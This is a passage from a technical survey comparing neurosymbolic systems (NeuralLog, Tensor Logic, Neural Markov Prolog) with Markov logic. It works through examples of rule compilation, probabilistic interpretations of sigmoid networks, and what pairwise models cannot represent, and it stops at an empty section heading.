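*NeuralLog* uses the same matrices with fewer restrictions. Each predicate gets a literal layer, which adds the results of a fact layer (the stored matrix) and one rule layer for each rule with that predicate in its head. Individuals can have numerical attributes, such as a length of 1.5, and rules can call functions, including entire neural networks. Stored facts can have at most two arguments because the version of TensorFlow that NeuralLog used had no sparse arrays with more than two dimensions.

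The paper claims that the logic of a program can be "easily identified" in the network and vice versa, and that this makes the model easier to interpret. This is plausible for the network's structure. A layer for the aunt rule multiplies by the *sister* matrix and then by the *parent* matrix, so a reader can write down the rule from those two names and their order. The trained weights can also go back into the program as weights on facts, whereas an NMP program contains no trained values. But if a rule calls a neural network, the program shows only that network's name.

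The paper also concedes that the network's meaning may not match the program's exactly. Its description of the compiler implies that the difference can be large. Take this rule:

```
contact(X,Y) :- friend(X,Z), colleague(Z,Y), neighbour(Z,Y).
```

The rule for contact(X,Y) requires a single friend Z of X who is both a colleague and a neighbour of Y. Suppose anna's friends are bob and carol, bob is dave's colleague, and carol is dave's neighbour. No single friend is both, so the rule does not imply contact(anna,dave). NeuralLog concludes it anyway, because it computes a vector of anna's friends and multiplies it separately by the *colleague* and *neighbour* matrices. Dave's entry is 1 in both resulting vectors, so the product of the two entries is also 1. TensorLog would have rejected this rule because of the loop between Z and Y. A reader can therefore recognise the program in NeuralLog's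 network and still be wrong about what the network computes.

In the paper's experiments, NeuralLog's predictions were better than those of TensorLog and another system, RelNN, on four data sets and about as good on a fifth.

### One kind of equation for logic and neural networks

Domingos generalises the matrix product to relations with any number of arguments. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. In his language, Tensor Logic, a program consists entirely of tensor equations:

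```
Aunt[x,z] = step(Sister[x,y] Parent[y,z])
Y[i]      = sig(W[i,j] X[j])
```

The first equation is the aunt rule, and the second is a layer of sigmoid units. In both, the system sums over any index that does not appear on the left, a convention called Einstein summation. Domingos argues that logical rules and neural network layers are the same operation, applied to true-or-false values in rules and to real numbers in layers. He writes a transformer, the design behind large language models, in about a dozen equations.

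The notation also shows which weights a network shares. This is a convolutional layer:

```
Features[x,y] = relu(Filter[dx,dy,ch] Image[x+dx,y+dy,ch])
```

*Filter* has no index for the position x, y, so the same weights apply everywhere in the image. In NMP, a reader has to infer this from the variables missing from the untethered list.

Learning is simple because there is only one kind of statement. Ignoring the step or sigmoid, the derivative of the left side with respect to one tensor on the right is the product of the others. For the aunt rule, the derivative of the count for x and z with respect to Parent[y,z] is Sister[x,y]. The user specifies which tensors are data or constants, and training determines the rest. A smooth function must replace the step during training because the step's slope is zero wherever it is defined.

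Domingos points out that one equation can represent every rule with the same pattern of shared variables. For example, we could store all relations in one tensor and write:

```
New[r,x,z] = sig(W[r,p,q] Rel[p,x,y] Rel[q,y,z])
```

With ten relations, W has 1,000 weights, one for every possible rule of this shape. The aunt rule corresponds to W[aunt,sister,parent], so a large value there is easy to read as support for that rule. Names make the trained weights easier to understand here because every index of W is a relation in the domain.

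### Reasoning with embeddings

So far, each person has a separate row in every matrix, and the program can't apply what it learns about one row to the others. Domingos also proposes representing each person by a vector of D numbers, called an embedding. He begins with random vectors of length 1. When D is large, any two of them are nearly orthogonal, meaning their dot product is close to 0.

To store a set of people, the program adds up their vectors. The dot product of this sum with one person's vector is about 1 if that person is in the set and about 0 if not. For a set of N people, the error has a standard deviation of about √(N/D). If anna has 100 friends and D is 400, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a cut-off at ½ misclassifies about 16% of people. With D = 2,500 the rate is about 0.6%, and with D = 10,000 it is below one in a million. A similar sum over pairs stores a relation, and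 rules can work directly on these sums. To limit the accumulated errors, Domingos suggests converting results back to true and false at intervals, possibly after every rule.

With learned embeddings, similar people have similar vectors, and a conclusion about one partly carries over to the other. Suppose the data record only that anna smokes, and the dot product of her vector with bob's is 0.6. The program then gives smokes(bob) the value 0.6. Domingos calls this analogical reasoning and controls it with a temperature T in the sigmoid:

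σ(x, T) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/T))

A higher temperature allows more reasoning by analogy. At T = 0, he argues, the table of similarities effectively becomes the identity matrix, so each person resembles only themselves. Reasoning would then be purely deductive and "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature". Different rules can have different temperatures, for example 0 for mathematical truths and higher values for rules that collect weak evidence.

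The formula alone does not have this effect. As T approaches 0, the output approaches 1 for any positive x, however small. Subtracting a threshold of ½ from x first, as in the test for random vectors, solves only part of the problem:

| Similarity to anna | Threshold | smokes(bob), T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.3 | ½ | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.65 | 0.998 | 1 |
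| 0.6 | ½ | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1 |

In the last row, lowering the temperature turns a weak analogy into a firm conclusion that does not follow from the facts. A higher threshold would block this conclusion, but contributions from several similar people add up and could still exceed the threshold. *Exactness at Inference* therefore lists near-orthogonal embeddings as a condition for exact deduction. That condition conflicts with the purpose of learning embeddings, since analogy depends on similar people having similar vectors. Separate temperatures do not remove the conflict if all rules use the same embeddings.

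The same paper lists further conditions. The system must already have an index for every individual, so a new person requires a larger tensor or a separate mechanism. The equivalence with logic covers only Datalog, a restricted form of Prolog without function symbols, and Domingos writes that handling functions would require additional machinery. Soundness guarantees only that conclusions follow from the rules and facts, so a program at temperature zero will apply a false rule consistently.

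Domingos claims transparency because a user can extract the inferred tensors at any point. For a relation between named people, the extracted tensor is a readable table, which is an advantage over a hidden layer. But most of the intermediate tensors in his transformer program are arrays of unexplained numbers, even though a user can extract them all. At temperatures above zero, even a readable table gives only the result, so an entry of 0.6 for smokes(bob) does not show that the value came from anna.

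### A rejection and the first tests

The journal version of *Tensor logic* (Domingos, 2026) adds a comparison with Markov logic, which combines logic with probability, whereas Tensor Logic combines it with embeddings. Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence rejected the paper. In a published review, an anonymous reviewer rated the submission "Bad" overall and found nothing new in it. The reviewer names TensorLog, the weighted logic language Dyna, and research on Datalog with numerical values as earlier sources of the central idea, and says that an AI system compiled the list of related work. No reply from Domingos accompanies the review.

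The reviewer is right that TensorLog already stored predicates as sparse matrices and computed inferences as matrix products. Tensor Logic covers more, including relations with three or more arguments and whole neural architectures, though the reviewer cites precedents for much of this too. The reviewer also objects that Domingos uses recursive equations over real numbers without addressing what they mean, and this objection matters regardless of who came first. With true and false values, repeatedly applying a rule must eventually stop producing new results, but with real numbers it may never stop. For example, if anna and bob are friends with each other, the number of paths between them grows without limit as longer paths are counted.

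Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, published code and three experiments, with feedback from Domingos. The first derives ancestors from 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people in the Bible. Each pass extends the known ancestor links by one generation and applies the step function:

A ← H(A + AP)

The program found 33,945 ancestor links and stopped finding new ones after 74 passes. The result passed checks that it was complete and that nobody was their own ancestor, which confirms that the code works. The equivalence it illustrates is a mathematical fact and needed no experiment. The computation took 163 seconds, which is slow for so little data. The published code uses full matrices, which need less memory than explicit grounding but no less arithmetic, so each pass performs about 7.7 billion multiplications, one for every grounding of the recursive rule.

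The second experiment trained embeddings and relation matrices on 245 capitals with their countries and 245 countries with their regions. The model then had to name a capital's continent by multiplying the two learned matrices. Shah and Zadrozny list seven such queries, all of which the model answered correctly.

The third used FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about 14,541 entities. The model ranks all entities as possible answers to a query, and its score is the average of 1/rank for the correct answer. It scored 0.307, compared with about 0.29 for TransE, a simple older method, and 0.478 for the best recent method. The embeddings also take up more space than the data, with 3.7 million numbers for 272,115 training facts.

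A further test on the same data removed direct links between pairs of entities and measured whether the model could recover them by combining two remaining links. The score was 0.335, and the correct answer came first in 24% of cases. Both remaining links were in the training data, so multiplying the stored matrices exactly would always have returned the correct answer, though possibly along with others. In this test, the learned embeddings lost information that the plain matrices contain. Domingos's claim of reliable deduction in embedding space depends on using learned embeddings at temperature zero, which Shah and Zadrozny did not test.

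## The probability distribution behind a compiled network

The sigmoid unit for smokes(bob) outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that bob smokes if all the unit's inputs are known facts. This was the case in the earlier example, where the unit for cancer(anna) and a Markov logic network gave the same answers. If an input is itself uncertain, the output can't be read this way, because the forward pass then doesn't follow the ordinary rules of probability.

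### A man who half smokes

The most direct way to turn a sigmoid network into a probability distribution is to read it as a Bayesian network, a directed graph in which each variable's probability depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Each unit becomes a true-or-false variable, and the sigmoid gives the probability that it is true given its parents' values.

Suppose the data do not record whether bob smokes, and the network gives smokes(bob) the value 0.5. This unit feeds cancer(bob) with weight 4 and bias 0. If bob smokes, his probability of cancer is σ(4) = 0.98, and if he does not, it is σ(0) = 0.50. Exact inference averages the two cases:

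0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.74

The forward pass averages first and applies the sigmoid afterwards:

σ(4 × 0.5) = σ(2) = 0.88

The compiled network treats the expected value of smokes(bob) as if it were the actual value, so bob counts as half a smoker, although in the Bayesian network smokes(bob) can only be true or false. *A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Schlesinger, 2017) shows that a feed-forward network makes this substitution at every layer.

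Shen and Cremers (2020), in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, find that the approximation is accurate only for small weights or where the activation function is nearly linear. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 4, both calculations give 0.55. However, KBANN starts its rule connections at a weight of 4, so a network compiled this way starts with a large difference between the two results.

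The substitution also removes dependence between outputs, as Schlesinger points out. Suppose smokes(bob) also feeds a second output, cough(bob), with the same weight. In the Bayesian network, learning that bob coughs makes it more likely that he smokes and raises his probability of cancer from 0.74 to 0.82. The forward pass gives 0.88 whether or not he coughs.

Networks use approximate inference despite these errors because it is faster. Exact inference has to sum over every combination of hidden values, and 50 binary hidden variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

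### Copying the hidden variables

In *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2023, presented at NeurIPS 2024), Li, Thomson and colleagues looked for a different distribution, one for which the forward pass is exact. Their construction has two steps.

1. **Separate shared parents.** Each unit that feeds several others gets one copy per outgoing connection, together with a copy of everything that leads into it. The copies have the same weights, but their values can differ. The graph becomes a tree for each output.
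2. **Multiply the parents.** Starting from the output, the construction replaces every parent by L copies, again with everything that leads into them, and divides the weight of each connection by L.

The trees grow quickly. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has seven units. The first step turns it into a tree with 15 nodes, and the second step, with L = 10, produces a tree with 8,421 nodes.

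The second step works by averaging. With two copies of smokes(bob), each with weight 2, there are three cases. Both copies are true with probability 0.25, one is true with probability 0.5, and neither is true with probability 0.25. Exact inference in the Bayesian network now gives

0.25 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.81

As L grows, the share of true copies settles at one half, and their combined input to cancer(bob) settles at 4 × 0.5 = 2, the value in the forward pass. Li and colleagues define their tree as a Markov network whose features are conjunctions, as in Neural Markov Prolog. That reading starts from a different number but has the same limit:

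| Copies | Weight of each | Bayesian network | Markov network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.741 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

### The two theorems

The theorem on matching probabilities covers any unit H in a sigmoid network. Let H have observed parents with values gⱼ and weights wⱼ, and hidden parents with weights θᵢ that are true with probabilities σ(pᵢ). As L goes to infinity,

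P(H = 1 | inputs) → σ( Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢσ(pᵢ) )

The right-hand side is the output of H in the forward pass.

To prove this, Li and colleagues sum out the copies of each hidden parent. The L copies of one parent multiply the odds that H is true by

[1 − σ(p) + σ(p)e^(θ/L)]^L

which approaches e^(θσ(p)). In the example this is e² = 7.39, and odds of 7.39 to 1 are a probability of 0.88. H also has a child of its own, and in a Markov network a child influences its parents. But the connection between them has a weight divided by L, so this influence on any one copy disappears in the limit.

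According to the theorem on matching gradients, the slope of the tree's log-likelihood with respect to each weight, with all hidden variables summed out, equals in the limit the slope that backpropagation computes from the cross-entropy loss, apart from the sign. If the record shows that bob has cancer, the slope of the loss for the weight of 4 is (0.88 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.060. In the original Bayesian network, the exact slope is −0.012, a fifth as large. Backpropagation is therefore the right way to train the tree but not the Bayesian network, which is why Li and colleagues regard the tree as the correct meaning of the neural network.

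For connections further from the output, the proof traces each path backwards. Each step contributes a factor equal to the slope of a sigmoid times a weight divided by L. The number of copies of the path also grows by a factor of L at each step, so the factors of L cancel and the result is the chain rule used in backpropagation.

### Writing the tree as formulas

Nobody could write out an infinite tree, but Thomson and Page encode it in a finite number of formulas for Neural Markov Prolog. They add two arguments to the body atom of each line. One names the unit that the copy feeds, which takes care of the first step, and the other is a list of copy numbers for the second:

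```
cancer(X) :- smokes(X).
cancer(X) :- smokes(X, cancer(X)).
cancer(X) :- smokes(X, cancer(X), [K]).
```

In the last line, K runs from 1 to L, and each grounding has weight w/L. Units further from the output get longer lists, such as [K,M]. The language does not allow an atom as an argument of another atom, so a working version would have to store the graph in the deterministic part of the program.

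Pryor asked in his review whether this part of the paper was a contribution or background. The theorems come from the earlier paper, and the encoding is new.

The encoding gives an ordinary Markov logic network for every finite L. For networks with infinitely many atoms, *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains* (Singla and Domingos, 2012) proves that at least one consistent distribution exists if each ground atom shares formulas with only finitely many others. This theorem does not apply to the infinite tree, where cancer(bob) has infinitely many neighbours and the weight to each is zero, but a consistent distribution may still exist. It is safest to read "the distribution of the infinite tree" as the limit of the probabilities in larger and larger finite trees, since the two theorems require only that limit.

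### An earthquake and a truck

Thomson and Page base their language on the further claim that any sigmoid network is equivalent to a pairwise Markov network with the same nodes, connections and weights. Li and colleagues give a proof for networks whose graph is a tree if arrow directions are ignored. The table above casts doubt on this result, because the two readings gave 0.741 and 0.965 for a single connection, which is a tree.

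A node with two unobserved parents makes the disagreement easier to see. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, describe a house that jumps if an earthquake shakes it or a truck hits it. Both causes are rare, with biases of −10. The jump has a bias of −20 and a weight of 20 from each cause, so one cause gives it an even chance. The graph is a tree, so the proof should cover it. Exact inference in the two networks gives these probabilities of an earthquake:

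| What is known | Bayesian network | Pairwise Markov network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| The house jumped | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| The house jumped and a truck hit it | 0.00009 | 0.99995 |

In the Bayesian network, as in human reasoning, once a truck accounts for the jump, there is no longer any reason to suspect an earthquake. This effect is called explaining away. In the Markov network, once we know that the house jumped, learning about the truck does not change the probability of an earthquake. Before any observation, this network also gives a probability of about one half that an earthquake and a truck have both struck, because the world in which all three variables are true scores as highly as the world in which all are false.

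The Bayesian and Markov networks give different probabilities because they make them add up to 1 in different ways. A Bayesian network divides by a separate sum for each variable, here 1 + exp(−20 + 20·quake + 20·truck), which changes with the values of the parents. A Markov network divides by one constant Z for all worlds. The proof in Li and colleagues' appendix gives each variable its own sum, so it produces the Bayesian network's probabilities, not the Markov network's. Even when the graph is a tree, the two agree only if each variable's sum is the same for all possible values of its unobserved parents, as it is when every parent is observed.

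Extra features can restore the equivalence. With one unobserved parent, changing its bias is enough, and with two, the Markov network also needs a feature that links them. In general, it needs features on larger groups of variables, as Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*. Hinton and colleagues found another exact equivalence, between an infinite Bayesian network with shared weights and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a Markov network with one hidden and one visible layer. This equivalence depends on additional layers in the Bayesian network, whose correlations cancel the explaining away.

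The theorem on matching probabilities holds despite this problem because its proof uses the Markov network from the start. Thomson and Page's claim, however, holds for networks with hidden units only in the limit.

### Beyond sigmoid units

Both theorems cover only sigmoid units. For ReLU units, Li and colleagues cite Nair and Hinton (2010). *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* adds up infinitely many sigmoid units with the same weights and biases shifted by −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on. The sum is very close to log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve that matches ReLU well for large inputs but poorly near zero. At zero, the curve equals 0.69 and ReLU equals 0. The argument makes an extension to ReLU plausible, but it adds two approximations to a result whose main attraction is exactness.

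For other non-negative activation functions, Li and colleagues suggest rescaling the outputs to serve as probabilities, as in batch or layer normalisation. They describe this as a further approximation and leave its analysis to future work. Shen and Cremers cover more functions directly by changing the type of variable. For example, a variable with the values −1 and 1 gives tanh, and one with several labels gives softmax, the usual output for choosing among classes. Their framework also includes convolutional and recurrent networks, but for these networks the forward pass is only approximate inference.

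### Fine-tuning with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Li and colleagues also used the tree to design a training method. They wanted to improve calibration, which means that events predicted with 80% probability should happen about 80% of the time.

Ordinary training computes hidden values from the inputs alone. A sampling method can draw hidden values that fit both the inputs and the recorded output, then adjust the weights to make those values more probable. Gibbs sampling draws them by resampling one true-or-false variable at a time, which is slow. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) updates all variables at once by simulating a particle moving over the probability surface, but it needs continuous values. The tree provides continuous values because the average of L copies of a hidden variable is roughly normally distributed, with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/L. As L increases, the variance shrinks and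 the hidden values stay closer to those computed in the forward pass.

The first experiments used artificial data from small Bayesian and Markov networks with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each data set had 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues trained a neural network for 100 or 1,000 passes through the data, fine-tuned it for 20 more with Gibbs sampling or HMC, and repeated every experiment 100 times. Since they knew the true probabilities, they could measure the average absolute error of the predictions. These are the results for data from Bayesian networks, in percentage points:

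| Weight scale | Training passes | No fine-tuning | Gibbs | HMC, L = 10 | HMC, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.66 | 1.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 2.35 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.26 | 3.36 | 3.31 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.28 | 7.61 | 7.65 | 7.26 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 100 | 18.60 | 19.28 | 19.61 | 18.48 |
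| 10 | 1,000 | 5.49 | 7.97 | 7.26 | 5.46 |

HMC with L = 10 helped at the two smaller weight scales and hurt at the two larger ones. On data from Markov networks, it reduced the error in five of six cases. The largest reductions came after 1,000 passes at small weights, where long training had damaged calibration. Stopping after 100 passes, without fine-tuning, worked better. At a weight scale of 0.3, this gave an error of 0.66 points, compared with 2.35 for 1,000 passes followed by HMC.

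In their second set of experiments, Li and colleagues made two yes-or-no tasks of 1,000 examples each from Covertype, a real data set about forest cover. The true probabilities are unknown here, so they used expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies across groups. HMC with L = 10 reduced the error in three of four cases, for example from 4.2 to 2.4 points on the first task after 100 passes. The exception was the second task after 100 passes, where the error rose from 4.3 to 7.7 points. A fifth of the examples were held out for testing, so each figure is based on about 200 predictions.

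The method is slow. In one of the artificial experiments, which used a network with nine units besides its inputs, 1,000 passes of ordinary training took 60 seconds, while 20 passes of HMC took 634 seconds and 20 passes of Gibbs sampling took 2,741 seconds.

HMC with L = 1,000 left the networks almost unchanged, which agrees with the theory. But this also means the benefits came from moving away from the infinite tree. At the best setting, L = 10, the normal approximation is rough and the hidden variables behave more like those of the original Bayesian network.

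### What a reader can do with the distribution

Li and colleagues expect their result to help with teaching and with interpreting neural networks. It replaces a vague idea of how the forward pass relates to probability with an exact one. If smokes(bob) outputs 0.7, any one copy of the variable has a probability of 0.7 of being true, given the inputs. A weight of 4 from this unit adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to the log-odds of cancer(bob).

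The copies are hard to reconcile with the unit's name, though. Bob either smokes or he doesn't, but the tree has infinitely many copies, and he smokes in 70% of them. If the network also predicts coughing, the copies that feed cancer(bob) are separate from those that feed cough(bob), so he can smoke for one prediction and not for the other.

The method works less well for reasoning backwards. Li and colleagues hope to use outputs as evidence about earlier variables, for instance to infer which genetic variants might produce a desired change in gene activity. In the Bayesian network with one copy of smokes(bob), a diagnosis of cancer raises the probability that bob smokes from 0.50 to 0.66, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.03. In the infinite tree, the probability stays at 0.50 in both cases because a child's influence on each copy vanishes. This follows from the same step of the proof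 that makes the forward pass exact. Useful backward inference therefore needs a finite L, as in the HMC experiments, and its results depend on the user's choice of L.

The theorems also hold for every sigmoid network, whatever its units are called, so a network with random weights has a distribution as precise as that of a compiled one. If the unit named smokes(bob) has come to track bob's age, the 0.7 is still an exact probability in the tree, but no longer the probability that bob smokes.

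## What compiled networks give up compared with full Markov logic

In Markov logic, a formula can connect any number of atoms, and the resulting distribution covers all of them jointly. Compiled networks give up part of this to make training fast. The clearest example is Neural Markov Prolog (NMP), where each interpreted line links only two atoms.

### Rules about three atoms

Take the rule that friends of smokers smoke, with X as anna and Y as bob. Let f, a and b equal 1 if friend(anna,bob), smokes(anna) and smokes(bob) are true, and 0 otherwise. The rule fails only when f and a are 1 and b is 0, so its truth value is

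1 − fa(1 − b) = 1 − fa + fab

If the records show that anna and bob are friends, f is 1 and the expression becomes 1 − a + ab. This is a bias on one atom and a connection between two, which NMP can express. If the records show that they are not friends, the expression is always 1 and has no effect. So when the records settle whether two people are friends, that fact only determines whether a connection exists, which is what the query in an NMP line does.

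If nobody knows whether they are friends, the three-atom product fab remains. The exponent of a pairwise Markov network contains only single atoms and products of two. These can't add up to a product of three, because every function of three true-or-false variables can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of those variables. Thomson and Page acknowledge that a formula with more than two ground atoms breaks the pairwise structure, and that their restriction sacrifices the ability to reason "concisely and clearly" from any given knowledge base.

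The restriction matters when the task is to predict friendships. Richardson and Domingos use a rule that two friends either both smoke or both don't, split into two clauses with weight 1.1 each. If we know who smokes, these clauses give the following probabilities of friendship:

| anna smokes | bob smokes | Log-odds of friendship | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
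| yes | no | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | −1.1 | 0.25 |

In a pairwise network without hidden units, the log-odds have the form c + ua + vb, so the first two rows must have the same sum as the last two, 2c + u + v. No weights fit here because the sums are 0 and −2.2. Such a network can learn that smokers have more friends than other people, but not that people befriend those who share their habits.

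Transitivity, the rule that friends of friends are friends, has the same problem. With x, y and z for friend(anna,bob), friend(bob,carol) and friend(anna,carol), the implication is 1 − xy + xyz and the conjunction is xyz. Both contain a product of three unknowns. If the database lists some friendships as certain, a programmer can use those to link the uncertain ones:

```
likely(X,Z) :- likely(Y,Z), friend(X,Y).
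```

This connects likely(bob,carol) to likely(anna,carol). But if friendship is mutual, the same line also creates the reverse connection, and the network has a cycle.

### A pattern that no pair of atoms reveals

In an extreme case, a pairwise model without hidden units learns nothing at all. Suppose two people are strangers exactly when only one of them smokes. There are four possible worlds, and we give each a probability of ¼:

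| smokes(anna) | smokes(bob) | stranger(anna,bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has an even number of true atoms. Each atom is true in half the rows, and any two columns contain each combination of 0 and 1 exactly once. Any two atoms therefore look like independent coin flips, although together they determine the third.

A pairwise model of these atoms has three biases and three connection weights:

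P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ )

The proof that it can only return the uniform distribution uses two facts about Markov networks from Richardson and Domingos.

1. The slope of the average log-likelihood for a weight is the frequency of its feature in the data minus the probability of that feature in the model.
2. When all weights are 0, the model is uniform. Each atom is true with probability ½, and each pair is true together with probability ¼. The data have the same frequencies, so every slope is 0.
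3. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so a point where every slope is 0 is a maximum. It is the only one, because no feature is a combination of the others.

The best pairwise model therefore gives each of the eight worlds a probability of ⅛, so half of its probability goes to worlds that can't occur, and more data would not fix this. Markov logic can capture the dependency with only one formula with a large weight, stranger(X,Y) ⇔ ¬(smokes(X) ⇔ smokes(Y)).

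### What hidden units restore

The proof assumes that the model contains only these three atoms, and adding hidden units removes the limit. *Representational Power of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Deep Belief Networks* (Le Roux and Bengio, 2008) proves that a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a pairwise model, can approximate any distribution over binary variables as closely as desired. The construction assigns a hidden unit to each world with a probability above 0. When that unit is on, it forces the visible units into its world, and its bias determines how often this happens. For k such worlds, k + 1 hidden units are enough, so five are enough for the strangers example.

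Montúfar and Ay (2010) lowered this number in *Refinements of Universal Approximation Results for Deep Belief Networks*. They cover the possible worlds with pairs of worlds that differ in only one atom, and the model needs one fewer hidden unit than there are pairs. No two of the four worlds above differ in only one atom, so covering them takes four pairs and the model needs three hidden units.

If the atoms may also have direct connections to each other, which a restricted Boltzmann machine forbids, a single hidden unit can handle any three atoms. Take the rule that friends of smokers smoke, with weight 1.1. The hidden unit is similar to KBANN's AND unit, with a weight of 2.95 to each atom and a bias of −2.5 × 2.95 = −7.38. Summing over its two values adds log(1 + exp(2.95m − 7.38)) to the exponent of a world in which m of the three atoms are true. This comes to 0.00, 0.01, 0.21 and 1.68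 for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The jump at m = 3 supplies the missing product of three, and direct connections correct the rest:

| Part of the network | Value |
|---|---|
| Bias of the hidden unit | −7.38 |
| Hidden unit to each of the three atoms | 2.95 |
| friend(anna,bob) to smokes(anna) | −1.28 |
| friend(anna,bob) to smokes(bob) | −0.18 |
| smokes(anna) to smokes(bob) | −0.18 |
| Bias of each of the three atoms | −0.01 |

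The network now gives the three atoms the same distribution as the rule, up to rounding, but it uses ten numbers instead of one. A reader who saw only these numbers would have trouble finding the rule. Every grounding also needs its own hidden unit, so transitivity among 100 people would need about a million hidden units. A programmer could name each unit after its grounding, but the name would fit only loosely, because the unit here is on with a probability of only 0.81 even when all three atoms are true.

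Training is also harder, because with hidden units the log-likelihood is no longer concave and training may miss a good solution. In the strangers example, training that starts with all weights at 0 would never change them. Le Roux and Bengio also call their construction impractical, because it can require as many hidden units as there are examples.

Pairwise models with hidden units can therefore represent the same distributions as Markov logic, at least approximately, but they lose the short statement of a rule in named parts. Richardson and Domingos prove that Markov logic can represent every distribution, but their construction uses one formula for each world and is no more readable than Le Roux and Bengio's. Markov logic is more readable only when a short formula captures the pattern.

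### Fixed direction and fixed questions

Other compilers allow longer rules. In a Lifted Relational Neural Network (LRNN), a rule unit can take any number of uncertain conditions. The methods differ from Markov logic in other ways:

| Method | Uncertain atoms in one rule | Cycles | Meaning of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | Any number, but no variables | Rejected | Value of the conclusion |
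| LRNN | Any number | Excluded, or the network becomes recurrent | Value of the conclusion |
| TensorLog | Any number, if the body has no loop | Cut off at a fixed depth | Weighted count of proofs |
| NMP | Two | Impossible in a single forward pass | Probability in an infinite tree, for sigmoid units |
| Markov logic | Any number | Allowed | Probability in one joint distribution |

All the compiled networks compute from conditions to conclusions, whereas a formula in Markov logic has no direction. For example, Richardson and Domingos give the transitivity of friendship a weight of 0.7. Suppose the only grounding is the one for anna, bob and carol. If anna is friends with bob and bob with carol, anna and carol are friends with probability σ(0.7) = 0.67. If bob and carol are friends but anna and carol are not, the probability that anna and bob are friends falls from 0.47 to σ(−0.7) = 0.33.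 An LRNN with the same rule could compute the first probability but not the second, because friend(anna,bob) is an input.

A user could add a second network for the reverse question, but the two networks' predictions might be inconsistent. Suppose one network predicts cancer from smoking with weight w, and another predicts smoking from cancer with weight v. Smoking multiplies the odds of cancer by e^w, and cancer multiplies the odds of smoking by e^v. In any joint distribution these two factors are equal, so if separate training produces w = 1.5 and v = 0.8, no joint distribution is consistent with both networks.

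Markov logic avoids such contradictions because all its answers come from the same distribution. It can compute the probability of any formula given any other, such as the probability that all of Anna's friends smoke given that somebody in the group has cancer. A compiled network can compute only the quantities it has output units for, and someone must supply its inputs. The infinite tree gives sigmoid networks a joint distribution, but in that distribution evidence about an output doesn't change the probabilities of earlier variables.

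Markov logic allows cyclic dependencies, so Anna's smoking can influence Bob's and vice versa. Richardson and Domingos point out that Bayesian networks must avoid cycles, a requirement that is especially hard to enforce in relational models.

### The cost of Markov logic

The flexibility of full Markov logic makes inference computationally demanding. Exact inference is at least as hard as in ordinary Markov networks, where it is #P-complete.

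Among 1,000 people there are a million possible friendships, and the transitivity rule has 1,000³, or a billion, groundings. *Tractable Probabilistic Reasoning Through Effective Grounding* describes how each ground rule becomes a clique, a group of variables that are all connected to each other. Each friendship occurs in about 3,000 groundings, so one pass of Gibbs sampling over all million friendships would check about three billion ground formulas, and sampling needs many passes.

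Richardson and Domingos reduce the computation by building only the part of the network that a query requires and ignoring any ground formula that the evidence already makes true. If the data list all friendships, this removes the transitivity rule completely. The rule takes a lot of computation when the friendships are uncertain, which is also when NMP can't express it.

Strict rules cause a separate problem for sampling. Gibbs sampling changes one atom at a time, and in the example of the strangers, any single change turns a possible world into an impossible one, so the sampler would never leave its starting world. Later Markov logic systems used the MC-SAT algorithm, but Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014) warn in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* that MC-SAT's guarantees depend on a perfectly uniform sampler, which actual implementations don't have. They refer to several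 complex examples in which the estimates were highly inaccurate.

Learning the weights is harder still. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a formula's weight is the number of true groundings of the formula in the data minus the expected number under the model. Counting the true groundings is already #P-complete in the length of the formula, and computing the expected number requires inference at every learning step. When Richardson and Domingos estimated the expected number with Gibbs sampling, it did not converge in reasonable time.

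They therefore maximised the pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of all atoms, each computed from the recorded values of its neighbours. For a single atom, this probability is

σ( Σᵢ wᵢ × (nᵢ if the atom is true − nᵢ if it is false) )

where nᵢ is the number of true groundings of formula i. This is a sigmoid unit with shared weights and known inputs. During training, a Markov logic network is therefore very similar to a compiled network with one layer. The joint distribution becomes important, and expensive, when someone asks a question with several unknown atoms.

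### What lifted inference recovers

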